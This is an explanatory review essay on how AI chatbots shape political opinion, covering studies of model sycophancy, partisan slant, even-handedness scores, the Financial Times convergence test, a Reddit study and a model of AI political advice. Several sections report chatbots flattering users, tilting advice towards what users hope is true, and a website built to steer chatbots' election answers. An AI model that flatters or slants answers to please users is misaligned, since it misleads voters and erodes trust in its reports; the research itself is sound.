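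Given these results, researchers should not use such models as substitutes for people in experiments on motivated reasoning. The results do not show that the models weigh evidence fairly, however. An instruction to justify one's party affiliation is a poor test of a model that has no party, and a model can be biased in ways that experiments designed for people would not detect. Most of the models were also small, inexpensive versions, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

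Personas did not make models respond to other people's opinions as humans do either. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 participants in an earlier experiment. Each model rated a political statement, saw the ratings that the real participant had seen, and could then change its own rating. The models' first ratings correlated only weakly with those of the individuals they were imitating (at most 0.31).

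The models also changed their ratings more than people did. For 11 of the 12 models, the changes followed other people's opinions more closely than the human changes had, significantly so for eight. This looks more like sycophancy towards a group than clinging to a belief for the sake of one's identity, although a short list of traits cannot capture everything that makes a real person stubborn. A simulation built from these models could make an intervention against polarisation look more effective than it would be with people.

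Yet a model that defers to others can still become more confident in its initial view when it reasons alone. *Martingale Score* measured this as the slope of the change in a model's confidence against its starting confidence. Suppose a model tends to move from 70% to 74% on claims it initially favours, and from 30% to 26% on claims it initially doubts. The changes average zero, but they differ by 8 percentage points while the starting confidences differ by 40, which gives a slope of 8/40, or 0.2, instead of the zero expected of a Bayesian.

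Random errors in rating a model's starting confidence would not easily explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, because such errors push the slope down. If a starting rating of 70% should have been 65%, a later rise in confidence will look smaller than it was. A change of style might explain the slopes, if models write tentatively at first and more firmly at the end without weighing the evidence differently. But style is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because greater entrenchment was also associated with lower accuracy. The pattern resembles the unmotivated form of confirmation bias in people.

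### What a slanted model does to its users

Jillian Fisher and colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether a biased model influences people by having Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from an ordinary, a liberal-biased or a conservative-biased version of ChatGPT. In both parties, people who used a biased version were more likely to lean in the direction of its bias than people who used the ordinary one.

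Republicans were open to influence from the liberal chatbot and Democrats from the conservative one, as people were in most of the persuasion experiments. If they had mainly wanted to defend their party, they should have resisted. The ordinary version may have leaned left, in which case the liberal version differed from it less than the conservative version did, and the sizes of their effects are not directly comparable. The biased versions were also deliberately slanted, so their effects do not show how much the milder lean of a commercial chatbot changes people's views.

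Whether slanted chatbots polarise people depends on whether both sides use the same one. In a hypothetical example, the average Democrat is at 30 and the average Republican at 70 on a policy scale, and a slanted chatbot moves each by 5 points. If everyone uses the same left-leaning chatbot, both averages move left, to 25 and 65, and the gap stays at 40 points. If each side uses a chatbot that leans its own way, the averages become 25 and 75, and the gap grows to 50. The second case may become more common, since most liberals and most conservatives chose the fact-checking chatbot from their own side when researchers offered them only partisan ones.

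The influence is probably greatest when people know little about a question. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises someone's confidence from 50% to 60%, but from 90% to only about 93%. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people with election questions wanted information, such as where candidates stood. But people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races and ballot measures, where voters have fewer party cues and less news coverage.

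### Reducing the slant

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to be neutral. The Polarization Research Lab reports that in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, this significantly reduced perceived left-leaning bias, especially among Republicans, and users were more satisfied with the answers. Hall told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their party. That is encouraging, given that participants in the sycophancy experiments preferred chatbots that validated them. The results may differ because people appreciate balance when comparing answers side by side but enjoy agreement when defending their own opinion in a conversation.

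A developer or customer can easily remove the instruction from a system prompt, so training may produce a more dependable result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports even-handedness with no system prompt, which separates the effect of training from that of the prompt. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, compared with 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for persuasion and for humorous stories that argue a political position. Mythos 5.1 also refused 2.1% of political requests, down from 5.1%, so its score did not rise because it was refusing both sides more often. However, many parts of the training could have changed between the two versions, so the comparison cannot show that the written rules about political balance caused the improvement.

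Anthropic designed the test, trained the models and supplied the judge, so outside checks are valuable. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from a machine-run website, reports a small outside check. A judge from another company found two newer Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 prompt pairs. Even a perfect result on 36 pairs would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 92%, so this check cannot confirm a score of 99%.

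Even-handedness can also conflict with the aim of reducing motivated reasoning. One trait that Anthropic used in training was "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". This protects users from a model with a political agenda. But the chatbots that reduced belief in conspiracy theories worked by challenging people with evidence, and a model that followed this trait strictly would do so only when a user asked. A more workable rule might be for a chatbot to correct factual errors whichever side they help, and to present several views where the dispute is about values. The chatbot would still need to be right about the facts and about which questions are factual.

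Even a politically balanced model will make some errors, and when many people rely on the same model, its errors may not cancel out as the independent mistakes of separate advisers can. Suppose five people each ask a different friend about a claim, and each friend is right 80% of the time. If the friends' mistakes are independent, the majority of the five will be right about 94% of the time. If all five instead ask the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time and gives them all the same answer, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, even though each person is as well informed as before.

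Such mistakes need not be partisan. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites tests in which chatbots invented electoral races and misidentified candidates. It also reports that between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on the survey's wording. Anthropic reports that about 10% of US conversations on Claude's consumer service touched on politics on Election Day in 2026.

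Asking a second company's model helps only if the two models make different mistakes. They may make the same ones, because developers train their models on much of the same public text, and The Decoder suggests that xAI may even have trained Grok on other chatbots' outputs. Three chatbots that give a user the same answer may therefore be closer to one source than to three independent ones.

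## What happens when whole populations consult chatbots?

The effect of chatbots on a country's opinions depends on how many people ask them about politics, what those people would otherwise have read, and how much the answers differ from person to person.

### How many people ask

Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots to get information about the election, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people in mid-October. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) lists candidates' positions and fact-checking among the most common uses. In a poll from the same autumn by AP-NORC, a US polling centre, 21% had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

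Other surveys have found figures as high as 40%, and much of the variation comes from differences in the questions. The 21% includes people who had not yet asked anything, and some respondents may count the AI summaries above search results as "AI". Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, cites a Pew finding that 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information, but that figure covers information of any kind.

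The share of people who ask chatbots about politics also depends on which group you measure it against. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, surveyed 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users had asked about politics. The people who had asked were equivalent to 13% of eligible voters.

AP-NORC (2026) found that daily use of chatbots in the United States rose from 6% to 11% between 2024 and 2026, and use of AI-powered search results rose from 7% to 15%.

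The effect of chatbots also depends on what they replace. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) indicates that people learn about as much from a chatbot as from looking things up themselves. People who switch from a search engine may therefore be no better informed, but those who switch from a social media feed might be.

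### The case for convergence

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews divides communication technologies into those that make a population's views of reality diverge and those that make them converge. The printing press caused divergence by helping Protestants spread their ideas and making contradictions between texts easier to see. Social media does so by giving each user a different feed. Network television had the opposite effect in the United States, where 90% of the sets in use at dinnertime in the mid-1960s were tuned to one of three newscasts.

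Matthews expects chatbots to work more like television. Developers train them on very similar text, and a chatbot that knows nothing about its user gives everyone much the same answer. His example is the death of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot in her car in Minneapolis. When people on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over, it answered that she had not, which displeased many conservatives. Claude, GPT and Gemini models gave similar answers. This is a favourable case for the theory, because all the models could draw on definite evidence from video and eyewitnesses.

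The philosopher Dan Williams makes a related argument in a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. Roper quotes him at length in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* Williams thinks social media moved influence away from experts and towards popular ideas that elites had marginalised. He thinks language models are moving it back, because AI companies want to sell expert-level intelligence, and partisan or false answers would make the product worse and expose them to lawsuits. He also thinks people may accept correction more easily from a chatbot, which can address their particular doubts patiently and without condescension.

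An essay on the blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) disputes that a medium has a built-in tendency of this kind. Traditional media were also centralised, but they undermined the expert consensus on climate change by giving lobbyists airtime for the sake of balance.

### How the *Financial Times* test worked

Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, tested the convergence argument for the *Financial Times* in March 2026. He used tens of thousands of answers to questions about policy and society, which Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies as data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. James Rosen-Birch describes the rest of the method in a critical article for UnHerd (2026). Language models played the part of users, some of them with opinions taken from the survey, and discussed political subjects with the major chatbots.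 Burn-Murdoch then calculated where each simulated user would end up:

new position = 0.8 × user's first position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

All the chatbots he examined moved users away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left. The result held when he accounted for partisans choosing different chatbots, and when the chatbots knew a user's politics. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism.

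No real person took part in these conversations, so the test measured what chatbots say and assumed how people would respond. Some invented positions, from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), show what the formula does with different answers:

| Two users start at | Chatbot positions | Users end at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 90 | 45 for both | 17 and 81 | 80 → 64 |
| 10 and 90 | 40 and 60 | 16 and 84 | 80 → 68 |
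| 10 and 90 | 0 and 100 | 8 and 92 | 80 → 84 |
| 45 and 55 | 40 and 60 | 44 and 56 | 10 → 12 |

The gap shrinks whenever the chatbots' positions are closer together than the users' are. The 20% weight affects only how much it shrinks. So Burn-Murdoch's real finding is that chatbots were more moderate than hardline users, even when they had information about who the user was.

Rosen-Birch objects that nothing justifies the 20% figure. The persuasion study that Burn-Murdoch cited for it tested models instructed to persuade people, and it did not find that everyone moves a fifth of the way towards a chatbot's position. Rosen-Birch also doubts that one language model's response to another can stand in for a person's. These are good reasons to ignore the size of the estimated effect, but weaker reasons to doubt its direction, because people in most persuasion experiments moved towards the chatbot's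 position.

Chatbots could still widen the gap between two sides if one side trusts them more. Suppose a left-leaning user at 50 on a belief scale and a right-leaning user at 60 both consult a chatbot at 45. If both move a fifth of the way towards the chatbot, the gap narrows from 10 to 8. If only the left-leaning user moves, it widens to 11. Such a difference in trust is plausible, since AI fact-checks in one pair of experiments worked better than human ones mainly for progressives.

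Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, but according to the article, he took it into account. Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Grok usually moved towards the views of the characters they were talking to, which seems to contradict the *Financial Times* result. Both findings can be true, because a chatbot can move towards a hardliner's views and still be more moderate than the hardliner.

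### Advertising and flattery

In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel accept that chatbots can reduce false beliefs but point out that the evidence comes from chatbots designed to challenge people. They expect commercial chatbots to develop differently, because of the same incentives that shaped social media. Facebook introduced its first engagement-based feed in 2009 because its advertising revenue depended on how much time people spent on the site. Divisive posts held users' attention, although nobody had set out to polarise them.

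OpenAI began showing advertisements to users of free ChatGPT accounts in early 2026, and within six weeks they were bringing in revenue at an annualised rate of more than $100 million. The company says that advertisements do not influence the answers. Brady and Finkel reply that the danger is the incentive to keep users coming back. A company that earns money from attention has a reason to build a chatbot that agrees with its users, because people enjoy agreement. A chatbot that adapts to each user could also flatter them more precisely than a social media feed can.

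Kotran argues that the incentives favour accuracy, because the most important customers are businesses, and lawyers and bankers need answers they can rely on. But a company can give the same model different instructions for different customers, so lawyers could get a blunt assistant while people with free accounts get a flattering one.

Little evidence so far supports Brady and Finkel's forecast. Across more than a hundred models, Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend since 2024 in how one-sidedly chatbots supported their users. Advertising in chatbots is too recent for this evidence to confirm or refute the forecast. The Princeton audit did find that ChatGPT's memory moved election answers slightly towards the user's own side.

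### Agreeing on a mistake

Even if chatbots bring opinions together, people may agree on something false. Matthews acknowledges that network television spread a narrow and slanted consensus. In 1961, the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) adds that the shared reality of the period helped the US government wage a war based on lies.

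Chatbots may share the error of favouring whatever policy already exists. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study in which six chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when it was already in place, but only about 34% of the time when the same trade-off was framed as new. If people everywhere took such advice, they might agree more with each other but become less willing to change a bad law.

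Chatbots can also rely on the same poor source. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* points out that many news organisations block the programs that collect text for AI companies, while some campaign websites do not. Models may then treat a party's own claims as neutral information. In an experiment the article describes, four chatbots all recommended the same party to left-leaning voters in Japan.

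Someone can also create a source for this purpose. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the US midterms. In tests by *The Washington Post*, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established nonprofit voter guides, but in a second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief as well. A citation does not mean that an answer was wrong, but a voter who checked one chatbot against another could have been getting information from the same website both times.

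### What happened on Reddit after ChatGPT's launch

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) estimates ChatGPT's effect on a real population, using 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. The researchers compared the three months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the three months before, then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if liberals' comments moved left by 0.001 between autumn and winter in the first year and by 0.004 in the second, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would be 0.003.

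To measure political slant, the researchers counted phrases that one party in Congress used more often than the other in 2021, such as "gun violence" or "illegal immigrants". On a scale from −1 to 1, liberals' comments moved left by about 0.003 after the launch and conservatives' moved right by the same amount. Wang and colleagues call this substantial because it would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its own side. A shift this small could do so only because most comments were close together on the scale. Hostility fell by about 0.004 on a scale where the average was 0.504, and toxicity fell by about 0.002 on a scale where the average was 0.173.

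The growth in polarisation came mainly from people who commented less often. Their comments also became longer and easier for a language model to predict. Comments that seemed to be AI-assisted tended to shift towards the view of the post they answered, reinforcing it when the commenter and the poster were on the same side and softening the disagreement when they were not. Wang and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with sycophancy.

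The evidence that AI wrote these comments is weak. The researchers labelled a comment as AI-assisted if it fell in the lowest 30% of a detector's scale for how human it seemed. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human, although three of the four periods in the sample came before ChatGPT existed. Its scores may still rank comments usefully, but people must have written many of the "AI-assisted" ones.

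Other events could also have caused the changes. The United States held midterm elections in November 2022 but not in November 2021, and a congressional committee recommended criminal charges against Donald Trump in December 2022. New subjects bring new phrases, which can register as a change in slant on this measure. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false launch dates, including one three weeks early, they found no similar polarisation. This makes a long-term trend or the election a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out something else that began in December. ChatGPT became available to the whole forum at once, so the researchers had no group without it for comparison.

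An even simpler possible explanation for the milder tone is that people calmed down after an election campaign. Hostility also fell in comments that the detector classed as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the forum's norms, but the end of the campaign could have had the same effect. A fall in hostility also doesn't reduce affective polarisation if it is equal towards both sides. Conservatives' hostility fell by 0.0058 when they replied to other conservatives and by 0.0055 when they replied to liberals, so the gap between the two barely changed.

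Wang and colleagues also emphasise that their study measured what people posted, not what they believed. Someone can post a chatbot's one-sided reply without changing their mind. The study covers three months in which people used an early chatbot, partly to write comments, whereas Burn-Murdoch simulated people asking newer chatbots for information. Chatbots could make online arguments more one-sided while making the people who ask them for information more moderate.

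### When hopes and beliefs differ

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, use a mathematical model to work out when political advice from AI would unite or divide people. The AI in the model knows more than the user and aims both to be accurate and to leave the user feeling well served. It therefore tilts its advice towards what the user would like to be true. This is a problem mainly when what the user would like to be true differs from what they already believe.

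A simplified example with an invented rule shows why. Suppose the evidence puts the best level of public spending at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI starts from 50 and adds half the difference between what the user hopes and what the user expects:

| User | Expects | Hopes for | AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Tom | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Rosa | 70 | 70 | 50 |

Ines and Tom begin with the same accurate belief. If they take the answers at face value, they end up 20 points apart. Rosa, who already believes what she would like to believe, gets an honest answer that corrects her. This is the opposite of the usual fear about echo chambers, which is mainly about people like Rosa.

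If Ines knows about the tilt, she can subtract 10 from the answer to get back to 50. In Egorov and Sonin's full model, users who understand the AI's incentives remove the predictable part of the bias. They still learn less than from an honest adviser, because the AI's messages also respond less to the facts. Users who already know more get more informative and less slanted advice.

The result depends on the assumption that chatbots respond separately to what users believe and what they hope. Egorov and Sonin propose testing this by varying the two independently in questions to a chatbot. For example, a researcher could write "I think this tax will fail, but I hope it works" in one message and "I think this tax will fail, and I hope it does" in another. Audits that vary only a user's party or ideology could not separate the two effects, because partisans' hopes and beliefs usually go together.

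*Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (2026), an article from Northwestern University's Kellogg School, reports Egorov's view that people torn between the two are probably the most likely to consult AI. If he is right, the people most exposed to this kind of distortion would be over-represented among those who consult it. His view is a guess about behaviour that the model does not test.

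### Who asks, what they ask and which chatbot they choose

Outside experiments, a chatbot can correct only people who ask. If a debunking conversation lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 15 points, but only 8% of believers ever had one, average belief among all believers would fall by 1.2 points. The visitors who finished a conversation on Costello's public debunking website were mostly highly educated Democrats, so the people who most need correction may well be unlikely to seek it.

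If people who are already well informed consult chatbots more often than others do, chatbots could make a country's beliefs more accurate on average while widening the gap between its best- and worst-informed citizens.

People who do ask may ask for evidence on only one side. Someone who asks for the best evidence that an election was stolen could get an accurate list of irregularities and never ask how many votes were affected. Kunda described this kind of one-sided testing, and an honest chatbot can prevent it only by adding information the user did not ask for.

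People may also choose a chatbot that suits them. The political economist Andrew Hall, quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business, asks whether it is good or bad if the AI someone picks for its values "only tells you things you already believe". In the formula from the *Financial Times* test, partisan chatbots can moderate extremists if the chatbots are less extreme than their users, but they move moderates further apart, as in the last row of the first table. Most people are not extremists, so a country could become more divided even if it had fewer extremists.

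Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* argues that companies should let users knowingly choose a model's political leaning instead of quietly adapting the advice to them. An open choice makes the bias easier to correct for, as Ines did when she subtracted 10, but it also makes it easier for users to avoid opposing views altogether.

Some AI answers reach people who never asked for them. Search engines show AI summaries to people who only wanted a list of links, and on X anyone can ask Grok to check a claim and everyone reading the thread can see the answer. The conservatives who disliked Grok's answer about Renee Good saw it because someone else had asked.
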